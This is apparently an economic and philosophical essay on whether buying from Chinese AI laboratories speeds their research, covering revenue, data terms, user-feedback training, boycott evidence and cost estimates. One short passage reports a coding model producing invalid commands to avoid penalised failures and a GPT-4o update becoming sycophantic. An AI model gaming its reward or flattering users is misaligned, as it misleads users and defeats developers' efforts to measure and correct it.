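Huawei has already been through something similar. In 2018 it introduced an AI server chip to compete with Nvidia's, which TSMC made for it in Taiwan. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and later stopped TSMC from making chips for it. At about the same time, Huawei lost many foreign customers because its phones could no longer come with Google's apps and several governments excluded its equipment from their 5G networks.

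Huawei's annual reports give these figures:

| Year | Revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 billion yuan | 132 billion yuan |
| 2020 | 891 billion yuan | 142 billion yuan |
| 2021 | 637 billion yuan | 143 billion yuan |
| 2024 | 862 billion yuan | 180 billion yuan |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, but its research spending did not fall. By 2024 revenue had almost recovered, and the company was spending 27% more on research than in 2020, before the drop. Huawei had large savings and a large home market to draw on. MiniMax and Z.ai have smaller businesses to fall back on, so they would depend more on investors if their sales fell.

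It is hard to say how much of the fall in revenue came from losing foreign customers. Without TSMC, Huawei couldn't make enough phones for customers in China or abroad, and in late 2020 it sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Its revenue in China fell by about 30% in 2021, at least as fast as its revenue abroad. Google's apps were already unavailable in China, so the chip shortage and the sale of Honor probably explain most of the fall there. They also explain part of the fall abroad, but some foreign customers who couldn't find a Huawei phone in the shops might not have bought one anyway.

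Losing TSMC did more visible damage to Huawei's technology. MERICS reports that Huawei had to redesign its next AI chip, with fewer processing cores on a larger piece of silicon, so that SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, could make it. Huawei had access to up to 70% of SMIC's most advanced capacity, but the best chip it is making in 2026 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

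Huawei's recovery in AI chips also relied on foreign parts. When analysts took apart its leading chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had the money to stockpile such parts and to keep paying its researchers for years while its products were behind. That money helped Huawei survive the chip controls, but seven years after the Entity List decision, the company had not regained its position against Nvidia.

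## Whether being used makes the models better

A laboratory that can't spend a customer's money on chips may still learn from what the customer does with its model. This benefit doesn't depend on how much the customer pays, so the laboratory can learn from a student who uses its free app and may learn nothing from a bank that pays for its API.

### How a developer learns from users

A developer can train its models on customers' conversations. A transcript of someone getting help with a spreadsheet shows what people ask for and how they phrase it. But the model wrote half of that transcript, including any mistakes in its answers, so the developer has to pick out the good answers or pay someone to correct the bad ones.

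Developers can use users' reactions to do some of this sorting. A programmer may keep the code a model wrote, delete it or complain about it. The model's developer can turn each reaction into a *reward*, a number that is higher for better results, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. Engineers can also learn from failures without training a model on users' words. If requests to read a certain type of file keep producing errors, engineers can find the cause and fix it.

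Cursor has published unusually detailed results. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simple version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer's chance of accepting is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

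0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step, so each step could draw on roughly 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before, assuming they otherwise worked as usual. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps programmers, but it doesn't show that the model got better at programming.

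Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, but it finds users much harder to simulate than computers, so it also trains the model on real use. It collects billions of tokens from users for each update and can release an update as often as every five hours.

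Training on users' reactions can also make a model worse. Composer began producing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding attempts with invalid commands instead of penalising them. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour short, simple suggestions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Its later post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* says that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

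Users' reactions also go out of date. Cursor's method works best with data from the version it is currently training, so a laboratory needs people using its latest model and can't simply store up years of reactions to use later.

### What the developers' terms allow

The main Chinese developers treat app users and API customers differently:

| Developer | App or personal subscription | API |
|---|---|---|
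| DeepSeek | May use conversations after removing identifying details, unless the user opts out | Apparently the same |
| Moonshot | May use conversations after removing identifying details, unless the user opts out | No training on customers' data |
| Z.ai | May use individual users' content | No use for development unless the customer agrees |
| MiniMax | May use content from Agent subscribers to improve its services | Depends on separate platform terms |

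DeepSeek leaves itself the most freedom with API data. Its *DSeek Terms of Use* (2026) count the API among its services and reserve the right to use inputs and outputs to improve its technology. The *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), which add rules for API customers, don't say whether DeepSeek trains on their data. API customers and other users have the same type of account, so the opt-out switch, "Improve the model for everyone", may cover API requests too.

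In Kimi's *Data processing & security*, Moonshot promises not to train on API inputs or outputs. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), people who use the app grant the company a free licence to use their conversations for "model optimization". Kimi's *Data Usage and Sharing* says they can opt out by writing to customer support, and that this may take up to 30 days after support checks their identity. Moonshot also doesn't train on data from customers on its business plan.

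Z.ai makes a similar distinction in its *Terms of Use* (2026), and its *Privacy Policy* (2025) states that it doesn't save the content of API requests. Its coding subscription is harder to classify. Subscribers are developers, but under Z.ai's *Subscription Terms* each subscription belongs to one person, not a company, which suggests the rule for individuals applies. If so, Z.ai may be able to learn from many of the 242,000 developers paying for the plan by March 2026.

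MiniMax has different terms for its API, Agent, audio and video products (MiniMax, *Terms of Service*, 2026). Customers with paid Agent subscriptions give MiniMax a licence to operate, improve and promote its services using what they generate (MiniMax, 2026).

American business customers get similar protection at home. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. So a firm that switches from OpenAI's API to Moonshot's pays a different company, but by default neither company trains on its data. Outsiders can't easily check these promises, and developers can revise them. Changes to DeepSeek's API terms, for example, take effect seven days after DeepSeek publishes them.

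### Data from hosts and home products

A downloaded model doesn't by itself send anything to its developer, which learns only what the user chooses to report or publish. With a third-party host, what happens to the data depends on the contract. Cloudflare, an American cloud company, offers MiniMax's M3 with "zero data retention". But GMI Cloud, another host, warns that some models may store customers' inputs or train on them, depending on the model's terms. So choosing an American host isn't always enough to keep data from a Chinese developer.

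When a firm builds a product on a rival's model, it normally collects the usage data itself. Cursor built Composer 2 from a Moonshot model, but Cursor receives the users' reactions and can use them to improve its own version. Moonshot can still read Cursor's published accounts of how it does this and try the same method on Kimi users.

Developers may get more data from anonymous trials. When OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter in 2025 under the name Quasar Alpha, it logged users' prompts and the model's answers. Z.ai's anonymous trial on OpenRouter and OpenCode in August 2026 handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. If Z.ai kept similar logs, it could have collected a very large sample of foreign programmers' work, whatever its usual API terms.

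### How much additional data helps

Economists have measured the value of additional data in older industries. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Patrick Bajari and colleagues studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon gathered a longer sales history for it, though each additional week helped less. Data on more products in the same line mostly didn't help.

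In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2022), Tobias Klein and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much data from past searches it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. The difference in quality came mainly from less popular search terms, for which the small engine had few past searches to learn from.

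Returns to user data diminish for a simple statistical reason. When a developer estimates something by averaging users' reactions, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of reactions, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If the developer has 10 million equally active users, one more user reduces the error by about one part in 20 million.

A laboratory's American users, even taken together, may add little by this measure. An estimated 930,000 people downloaded the Kimi app in the week after K3's release, about 86,000 of them in the United States. Without those American users, the random error in what Moonshot learned from the group would have been about 5% larger. The difference would be smaller if Moonshot also included data from its existing users, most of whom are probably in China.

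But this calculation treats all users as interchangeable, and the search study suggests they aren't. Suppose Moonshot has 100 million conversations, only 200 of them about American insurance claims. An American insurer that supplied another 200 would add 0.0002% to the total but double the data on that subject, which would cut the random error there by about 29%. Foreign customers could matter in this way for English-language legal work, American business software and other tasks that Chinese users rarely bring.

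Two things limit the effect. An insurer would probably use the API or run the model itself, and Moonshot doesn't say it trains on the data in either case. And better handling of insurance claims might win Moonshot more American customers without improving its models' general ability much. Similarly, in Bajari's results, data about one product did little to improve forecasts for another.

A laboratory can also replace missing user data. Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other developers of language models trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples. Chinese laboratories already buy such data from American firms, and some copy the answers of American models. If foreign users left, a laboratory could spend more on these sources, so the loss would be partly financial.

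Live users may become harder to replace as models take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect to get feedback less often but to learn more from each piece, because users will judge finished results rather than single edits. A developer could then learn more from one company's verdict on a week of an agent's work than from thousands of accepted suggestions. Failures are already an exception to the averaging rule, because the first clear report of a fault can lead to a fix for everyone, while the thousandth adds almost nothing.

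### What outside developers contribute

Open-weight models can also improve through the work of people who share no usage data. The number of derivative models gives some idea of how many people work with them. By November 2025, Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models based on Qwen, The Wire China reports, and Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama in new derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face each month. Luong gives a lower figure, over 100,000, for March 2026, so the two totals probably count different things.

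Alibaba is unlikely to learn much from most derivatives of its models. Many are compressed copies that run on smaller computers, or versions with a little extra training for one job. A useful contribution has to contain something the original laboratory didn't know and can reuse, such as a correction or a better training method.

In October 2025, a developer working with vLLM, a free program for running language models, investigated why Kimi K2 often failed to use outside tools correctly when run on vLLM. Part of the problem was a formatting template that Moonshot distributed with the model, and Moonshot corrected it. DeepSeek has benefited from vLLM more directly. It disclosed in April 2025 that its own serving software was a heavily modified copy of vLLM.

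Faster serving software can be worth far more than a customer's fee. Z.ai spent about 702 million yuan on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If outside developers had cut that cost by 10%, Z.ai would have saved about 70 million yuan ($10 million). Earning that much gross profit in the same six months would have taken around 700 customers the size of the hotel chain.

Z.ai probably gets much less than this from foreign adoption, because outsiders often rediscover what a laboratory already knows. In May 2025, SGLang's developers, who make another free serving program, published a way to run DeepSeek's models at nearly the speed DeepSeek had reported for its own system. This helped other hosts, but DeepSeek already had a system that fast. Much of the outside work is also for Nvidia chips, so it is less useful to a Chinese laboratory when it serves customers on domestic chips.

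Some contributions would have happened without foreign users. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a modified version of Muon, a training method that the researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators published in 2024. They didn't need Kimi to develop Muon, and Moonshot could have used the method even if nobody outside China had adopted its models.

A firm that downloads Qwen therefore usually contributes nothing to Alibaba's research. But firms whose engineers report faults or publish their code may help Alibaba more than a paying customer would.

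### Thomson Reuters and Harvey

Thomson Reuters and Harvey adapted Chinese models for legal and professional work, a field that Chinese laboratories might find hard to learn about from their own users. Thomson Reuters turned Qwen into Snowdon, then built Thomson-1 on it. Nolan reports that Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, said deeply specialising an open model could produce capable AI at lower cost. Thomson-1 is an in-house model, and there is no public sign that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, received data, improved parameters or money in return.

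Moonshot can learn somewhat more from Harvey's model, Tenet. According to Nolan, Harvey said that Tenet outperformed K3, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Moonshot now knows that additional training can raise K3 to that level. But the valuable part is Harvey's legal data and training methods, and there is no public sign that Harvey has shared them with Moonshot either.

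Both firms have good reasons to keep such work private, since a competitor could use it too. In general, owners of commercial derivatives are probably less likely to publish the more valuable ones. Harvey used to customise models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the American laboratories may have lost some of its business. To match Tenet, Moonshot would have to find its own lawyers to write and grade the training tasks.

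## Whether one buyer among millions makes a difference

The small-buyer argument is that one customer's bill is too small to matter. It is a version of what philosophers call the *inefficacy objection*, the claim that if one person's act changes nothing, its effects give that person no reason to avoid it, even when many such acts together do great harm.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the objection using the examples of factory-farmed meat, voting and climate change. The arguments about meat also apply fairly well to AI, because they depend on how a supplier responds to a small change in sales.

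### Thresholds

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens. The *expected effect* of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher had replaced each chicken as he sold it.

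Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total sales, not on being the 25th to buy. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by staying away. If 67 people buy one, none of them could have, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. For a customer who doesn't know the day's total, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is 1 in 25, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is still one chicken.

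The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect of one sale either. If every thousandth sale triggers a response a thousand times as large as the average effect of a sale, the expected effect of one sale is 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 times the average.

The same reasoning applies to servers. Suppose Z.ai bought a server with eight H200 chips each time it earned another $890,000 in gross profit, which is roughly the server's unofficial price. The hotel chain provides about $29,500 of gross profit a year, so about 30 such customers would pay for one server a year. The chain would have roughly a 1 in 30 chance each year of determining whether Z.ai bought another server, so its expected annual contribution would be about a thirtieth of a server, worth $29,500.

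This differs from giving each buyer an equal share of the total effect, which Kagan rejects. If five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal shares would credit each with five lives, although any one of them could have left without anyone dying. Dividing a laboratory's total foreign sales by its number of customers can mislead in the same way. The average approximates one customer's effect well only if the laboratory is about as likely to be near a threshold as anywhere else.

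Kagan accepts that a buyer with better information might reach a different answer. A customer who knew for certain that 66 other people would buy chicken that day would know that a 67th purchase would change nothing.

### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that buyers often do have better information. His example is a man who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. The man sells between 14,000 and 16,000 a month and always prints 20,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. So there is a threshold, but one more sale has almost no chance of crossing it.

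The expected effect of one more sale depends heavily on how far typical sales are from the threshold. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. With the threshold at 18,000, the expected effect of one more sale is about 0.00000006 of a shirt. If the threshold were 15,500, it would be about 2.4 shirts, which is more than the one shirt the customer bought.

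Budolfson thinks real supply chains have many such buffers. Shops and wholesalers regularly have meat left over, some of which ends up as dog food. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budgets allow, so a one-cent change in the price of beef cattle hardly affects how many they raise. Even a small buffer is enough if it can reliably absorb one customer's purchase.

An AI laboratory could have buffers too. For example, it might add a $50 million training run for each full $50 million of gross profit it earns in a year. The table shows how much the hotel chain's $29,500 would add to that laboratory's expected training budget, assuming that errors in the profit forecast follow a bell curve.

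| Forecast gross profit | Typical forecast error | Expected addition to training |
|---|---|---|
| $70 million | $25 million | About $29,000 |
| $70 million | $5 million | About $40 |
| $95 million | $5 million | About $71,000 |

When the forecast error is large, the chain's expected effect is close to the average effect, as Kagan would predict. When the error is small and the threshold is $20 million away, the effect nearly disappears, as Budolfson would predict. But if the laboratory is only $5 million short of another training run, the expected effect is more than twice the gross profit the chain provides.

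The relevant forecast is the customer's, because the customer makes the choice. Customers, like other outsiders, rarely know a laboratory's profits to within a few million dollars or what would make it add a training run, so the average effect is usually a reasonable starting point. But they sometimes know that a laboratory has a financial buffer. After Z.ai's July share sale, for example, anyone could read that the company had money for years of research.

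Money also differs from T-shirts in that a laboratory can save it. In Budolfson's example, unsold shirts fall apart after a month, so none are left for the next. A payment that doesn't help fund a training run this year may let the laboratory start the next one sooner. A large reserve may therefore delay a payment's effect rather than remove it, though a delay of several years would remove most of the effect on the rival's pace in the near future. If the laboratory always runs short of chips or staff before money, the payment may never have any effect.

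A buffer can also keep a group's choices from making a difference. If T-shirt sales would have been 16,000 and 2,000 more people buy one, the man still prints 20,000 the next month. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother apply equally to the group. For example, if investors would replace up to $50 million of a laboratory's lost sales, a boycott that cost it $30 million would fail however well its members cooperated. A firm that excuses its own purchases by citing such a buffer should therefore expect small boycotts to fail too.

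### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky accepts that one purchase may have no real chance of changing the outcome, but she doesn't think this makes the choice pointless. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart, which will carry the water to 10,000 men suffering from thirst in the desert, who will share it equally. One more pint gives each man only a drop, which seems too little for him to feel, but all the pints together would relieve his thirst.

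In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making the difference between that outcome and another. Many people vote because they think their vote helps elect their candidate, even though they don't expect it to decide the election. She thinks they are right that it helps.

On this account, a contribution counts as help only if it meets two conditions, which Asker (2023) sets out in *The problem of collective impact*. When a person acts, it must still be possible for the outcome to fail partly because too few people do the same, and possible for it to happen partly because enough people do. Asker gives the example of passengers who scoop water out of a sinking ship that has perfectly reliable automatic pumps. The scooping may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it doesn't help, because the pumps would have saved the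 ship anyway.

In early 2026, investors wanted to put so much money into DeepSeek that they would probably have replaced any revenue it lost from foreign customers, so a customer who left wouldn't have helped to slow its research. Avoiding purchases from a laboratory that depended on its customers' money could count as helping to slow it, provided that enough other customers might do the same.

Asker argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards. Nefsky wants a reason that applies across the important cases and is strong enough to outweigh a small gain in pleasure or convenience. Asker denies that helping provides such a reason. This matters for AI because a firm that avoids a cheap model can give up much more than a small convenience.

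Nefsky compares the duty to one of avoiding flying and driving "enough of the time", so by analogy a firm could use a rival's model occasionally and still do its part. But her argument is about what a buyer has reason to do, and accepting it doesn't change how much the buyer affects the rival's pace.

### From the bill to the training run

Kagan's and Budolfson's arguments apply to different links between a customer's payment and a better model. The clearest link is revenue, because AI companies charge for API access by usage. For example, each exchange handled by the customer-service agent priced earlier adds $0.00055 to its owner's bill from Z.ai, with no threshold to cross first. Subscription revenue changes in larger steps, since a subscriber may pay the same for ten requests as for a thousand, but the company still loses the whole monthly fee when one subscriber cancels.

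Budolfson argues that a shopper may not even affect a factory farm's revenue, because so many businesses stand between them. That argument doesn't apply to someone who pays an AI laboratory directly. His example of household electricity is closer, since power companies, like AI laboratories, meter what they sell. He accepts that switching on a light changes the household's meter reading, but says the change is too small to affect how much power the company produces. Similarly, one AI customer can change a laboratory's revenue without changing how many chips it orders.

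The threshold argument applies best to chip orders when a laboratory spends its money as it comes in. Z.ai was close to doing this in the first half of 2026, when it had used nearly all the money from its January listing. After its July share sale, it had a large cash buffer. Sales don't affect some obstacles, such as China's limits on H200 imports.

Funding rounds can also work either way. Z.ai told investors in August that its annualised revenue was $1.6 billion. If it rounds such figures to the nearest $100 million, the hotel chain's $120,000 has about a 1 in 833 chance of changing the figure that investors see. Any such change would be $100 million, so the expected change is still $120,000, and rounding alone doesn't protect a laboratory from the effect of losing a customer. DeepSeek's first round was more like the T-shirt business, because investors wanted to put in far more than the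 company wanted to raise.

A laboratory usually starts a major training run only when it has the chips, data and methods it needs, so one more customer is unlikely to decide whether the run happens. But the laboratory can adjust the length of a run in small increments. If a three-month run cost $50 million, the chain's $29,500 would pay for about 76 more minutes, which would improve the finished model too little for anyone to notice.

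Kagan also has an answer to cases like this. He imagines 1,000 people who each control a switch on a torture machine, where one more switch supposedly never makes a difference the victim can feel. If that were true at every step, a victim who felt no pain at the start would still report none after all 1,000 switches were on. So at least one switch must make a noticeable difference. By the same logic, if a much longer training run produces a noticeably better model, at least one of the extra minutes must make a noticeable improvement. Asker reports that Nefsky doesn't accept this kind of argument. The dispute matters less for how fast AI advances, because a model that arrives a minute earlier is still earlier even if nobody notices.

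### The French wine boycott of 2003

A group of customers can cross a threshold that none could reach alone, but each may be tempted to let the others make the sacrifice. In early 2003, after France opposed the American-led invasion of Iraq, some Americans called for a boycott of French goods, especially wine. Economists have disagreed about whether enough people joined to reduce sales.

Chavis and Leslie (2008), in *Consumer boycotts*, concluded that many people had joined the boycott of French wine. They estimated that sales would have been about 13% higher over six months without it, and about 27% higher in the week when the boycott had the largest effect. By eight months after the war began, they no longer found a significant effect on weekly sales.

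Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no boycott effect. French wine's share of supermarket wine revenue fell from 3.11% in the four months before the boycott to 2.55% during it. But Americans buy more French wine around the winter holidays, and its share had already been falling. Once the researchers allowed for both, the estimated effect was 0.007 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from zero.

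| | Chavis and Leslie | Ashenfelter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Four cities | Markets across the United States |
| Sales data | Weekly, December 2001 to November 2003 | Four-week periods, September 2001 to May 2003 |
| Dates of the boycott | Eight weeks from 17 March in simpler tests; based on newspaper coverage in the main one | 27 January to 18 May |
| Main result | Sales 13% higher without the boycott | No effect |

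The long decline explains part of the disagreement. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that French wine's share of all wine sold was falling by about 0.03 percentage points every four weeks, or about 0.4 points a year, which is 14% of its average share. In several of their simpler tests, Chavis and Leslie compared spring 2003 with spring 2002, so they could have mistaken much of this decline for a boycott. When they allowed for a separate trend for each country or region, they estimated that sales dropped by only 5%.

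Their 13% estimate is harder to dismiss, because it allows for holidays and trends. It also assumes that the boycott grew stronger as newspapers wrote about it and then gradually weakened. Ashenfelter and colleagues did not examine this method further.

The result also depends on the dates chosen. When Ashenfelter and colleagues counted only the eight weeks from 24 March, they found that French wine's share of national sales fell by about 0.3 percentage points, roughly a tenth of its usual level, after allowing for holidays and the long decline. They suggested that opponents of the war had bought extra French wine in February and then bought less in April and May. They found no significant drop in their more detailed data on individual brands after the same adjustments.

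The boycott may have reduced sales by about 5% to 10% for a few months, or it may have had no effect. Neither study found a lasting effect, although Ashenfelter and colleagues' data end too early to show what happened that summer.

Other evidence suggests that political disputes do affect what people buy. Pandya and Venkatesan's *French Roast* (2016) found that American supermarket brands with French-sounding names lost market share during the same dispute. Chavis and Leslie, however, found no significant change for Californian wines with French-sounding names. *Do Political Conflicts Influence Daily Consumption Choices?*, from efl – the Data Science Institute, found that worsening relations between the United States and China led Americans to visit Chinese restaurants less. The restaurants were in the United States, so much of the cost presumably fell on local businesses rather than China.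 Similarly, a boycott of an American company's product built on a Chinese model could hurt that company but cost the Chinese developer nothing.

How easily customers can find a substitute may also matter. Chavis and Leslie found that the boycott affected the cheapest French wines most over the six months, and suggested that people who buy cheap wine may not care much which one they drink. Sales of wines costing about $12 to $26 did not fall. AI customers can also switch, but leading American models often cost several times as much as Chinese ones. Many customers would therefore have to give up more to join an AI boycott than wine buyers did to avoid French wine.

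### Individuals, large firms and governments

A buyer can also have a larger effect by influencing other buyers. Kagan sets this aside in his main argument but says it is often significant and may be decisive. Suppose each firm that leaves a rival laboratory leads *r* similar firms to leave, and each of those leads *r* more. If *r* is less than 1, the total number of firms that leave is:

1 / (1 − *r*)

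If *r* is 0.1, one departure leads to about 1.1 departures in total. If *r* is 0.5, it leads to two. For an individual subscriber who tells nobody, *r* is zero, and the only direct effect comes from that person's fee and data.

A large firm can matter even if nobody copies it. At Z.ai's API margin, one customer spending about $3.6 million a year would alone generate enough annual gross profit to buy the $890,000 server. Its effect on chip orders therefore depends much less than a small customer's on whether the laboratory is close to the threshold for ordering another server.

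Other companies may also notice when a well-known firm changes supplier. The best example of firms following another's public boycott comes from Denmark. Ashenfelter and colleagues describe how a major retail chain stopped marketing French products in 1995, after France announced nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and other retailers joined it. But all of Denmark's political parties had protested the tests, so the other retailers may have been responding to public opinion rather than to the first chain.

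There is no comparable evidence for AI. Airbnb and DoorDash attracted attention by using Chinese models, but other firms could see the same low prices and might have tried the models anyway. American companies on OpenRouter were already sending more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models in February 2026, months before DoorDash announced its switch. To measure DoorDash's influence, researchers would need to compare firms that noticed the announcement with similar firms that didn't.

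Being well known doesn't guarantee influence either. Bill O'Reilly, a Fox News host, repeatedly promoted the boycott of French wine on television. When Chavis and Leslie separated the effect of his comments from that of newspaper coverage, they found no sign that he had persuaded more people to join.

A government can change many purchases without persuading each buyer by setting a procurement rule for its agencies and contractors. The rule's effect is the combined change in all their purchases, including any switches to other Chinese models. If the rule costs a laboratory $100 million in sales and investors would replace only $50 million, the laboratory still has $50 million less. If investors would replace all of it, the rule won't slow the laboratory's research by cutting its revenue.

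## Estimates for a subscriber, a firm and a whole market

Customers who know what they spend can estimate how much research a rival laboratory gains from it. The estimate multiplies the steps between a payment and a better model:

*A* × *f* × *s* × (*g* + *eK*) × *r* × *c*

- *A* is the customer's annual spending.
- *f* is the share of the sale that other buyers would not replace if the customer left.
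- *s* is the share of the payment that reaches the laboratory.
- *g* is the laboratory's gross margin.
- *eK* is the extra capital the laboratory raises from investors for each dollar of annual revenue. This *investor multiplier* counts only in a year when the laboratory sells shares.
- *r* is the share of this money that the laboratory puts into research.
- *c* is the progress an extra research dollar buys, compared with an average dollar in the existing budget. It is 1 if only money limits the laboratory and 0 if extra money achieves nothing.

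The formula gives the extra research money if *c* is left out. Including *c* adjusts that amount for the shortage of chips, and the result could be called *effective* research money.

### A subscriber paying Z.ai $200 a month

A $200 monthly subscription costs a little more than Z.ai's top individual coding plan, which is 1,078 yuan (about $160) a month in China, according to 金融界's *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026). It comes to $2,400 a year, of which Z.ai would keep about $590 at its 24.6% margin. Z.ai spent $317 million on research in the first half of 2026, or about $1,200 a minute, so $590 would pay for roughly half a minute of research.

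This simple figure leaves out the other steps. The full estimate depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sale not replaced (*f*) | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Share reaching Z.ai (*s*) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gross margin (*g*) | 10% | 24.6% | 50% |
| Investor multiplier (*eK*) | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Share put into research (*r*) | 70% | 88% | 100% |
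| Progress per extra dollar (*c*) | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| **Extra research money per year** | $50 | $955 | $6,000 |
| **Effective research money per year** | $5 | $318 | $6,000 |

The share not replaced changed suddenly on 31 July, when Z.ai lifted its limit on new subscriptions after expanding its computing capacity (吕, 2026, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*). Until then, Z.ai had been limiting subscriptions because of high demand, so somebody else would probably have taken a departing subscriber's place. The low value allows for the shortage partly returning.

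For the investor multiplier, *K* is 4, as in Z.ai's July share sale, and *e* is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The middle value of *c* is a third because the unofficial price of H200 servers roughly tripled in a year. The low value reflects the years of research money Z.ai already had after July. But *c* is unlikely to be close to zero, because Z.ai was still finding computing power to buy. Its prepayments for computing services and other items rose from 116 million to 1,244 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

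The low and high results are extreme because they require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. If the assumptions are independent, some of the errors should cancel out. One way to allow for this is to take the logarithm of the factor by which each assumption changes the answer, square the logarithms, add them and take the square root. Converted back from a logarithm, the result is a factor of about six either side of the middle estimate, or a range of $53 to $1,800 a year.

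A subscriber who uses the plan heavily could even leave Z.ai with less money for research. Z.ai's *Plan Update Announcement* (2026) valued the usage allowed under some of its older plans, at API prices, at 15 to 30 times the subscription fee. With a 24.6% margin, usage priced at $1 costs Z.ai about $0.75 to provide. A subscriber paying $200 a month who used the full allowance on a 15-times plan would cost Z.ai about $2,260 a month, over $2,000 more than the fee.

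Under those plans, Z.ai would lose money on a subscriber who used more than about 4% to 9% of the allowance. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the 24.6% margin is an average that includes subscriptions, and API sales alone may earn more. Z.ai stopped selling these plans to new customers on 30 July and introduced plans with usage credits. The top plan now costs more than twice its earlier price of 469 yuan, which should make heavy users less expensive for the company.

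### A firm spending $5 million a year

A firm that spends $5 million a year on Z.ai's API pays about 2,100 times as much as the subscriber. Under the same middle assumptions, it gives Z.ai $2 million of extra research money a year, or about $660,000 of effective research money, which is 0.1% of the research budget. The more realistic range is $110,000 to $3.8 million.

If the firm instead spends the $5 million on rented servers and runs a downloaded copy of a Z.ai model, *s* and the result are both zero. Z.ai might still benefit if the firm's engineers published faster serving software. A 0.4% cut in serving costs would save Z.ai about as much as the gross profit it would lose if the firm left its API.

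Renting from a host can fall anywhere between these two cases. If the firm spent the $5 million on Kimi K3 through a cloud that paid Moonshot 30%, Moonshot would receive $1.5 million and have almost no serving costs. Under the other middle assumptions, it would have about $1.3 million more for research, nearly two-thirds as much as Z.ai would get from the API contract.

### All Chinese models on OpenRouter

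Based on the figures given earlier, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed between 111 trillion and 191 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, depending on how many lower-ranked models were Chinese. The middle of that range is about 150 trillion a week, or 7,800 trillion a year at that rate.

The price of these tokens depends heavily on *caching*. An AI agent often resends the same instructions and files with each request, and a host can store its earlier processing of them and charge much less for the repeated part. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* gives figures for each host of that model, and on average about 90% of input tokens come from the cache.

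The share of tokens that the model writes also matters, because they cost the most. In one developer's bill, posted on tech-for-dev, a DeepSeek model wrote only 2% of the tokens. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) assumed 60,000 tokens read and 12,000 written for a typical agent task, which makes the share 17%. The middle estimate here uses 5%. At DeepSeek's off-peak API prices, as listed by LLM Reference, a million tokens would then cost:

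| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 85.5% | $0.003 | $0.003 |
| New input | 9.5% | $0.15 | $0.014 |
| Output | 5% | $0.60 | $0.030 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **$0.047** |

DeepSeek charges double at peak hours, and other hosts set their own prices. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $0.061 per million tokens for V4.1 Flash, weighted by each host's share of the tokens and calculated with the same mix. At that price, a year of Chinese-model traffic costs $470 million. The low estimate is $223 million, based on 111 trillion tokens a week with 2% output, and the high estimate is $1.4 billion, based on 191 trillion tokens a week with 17% output.

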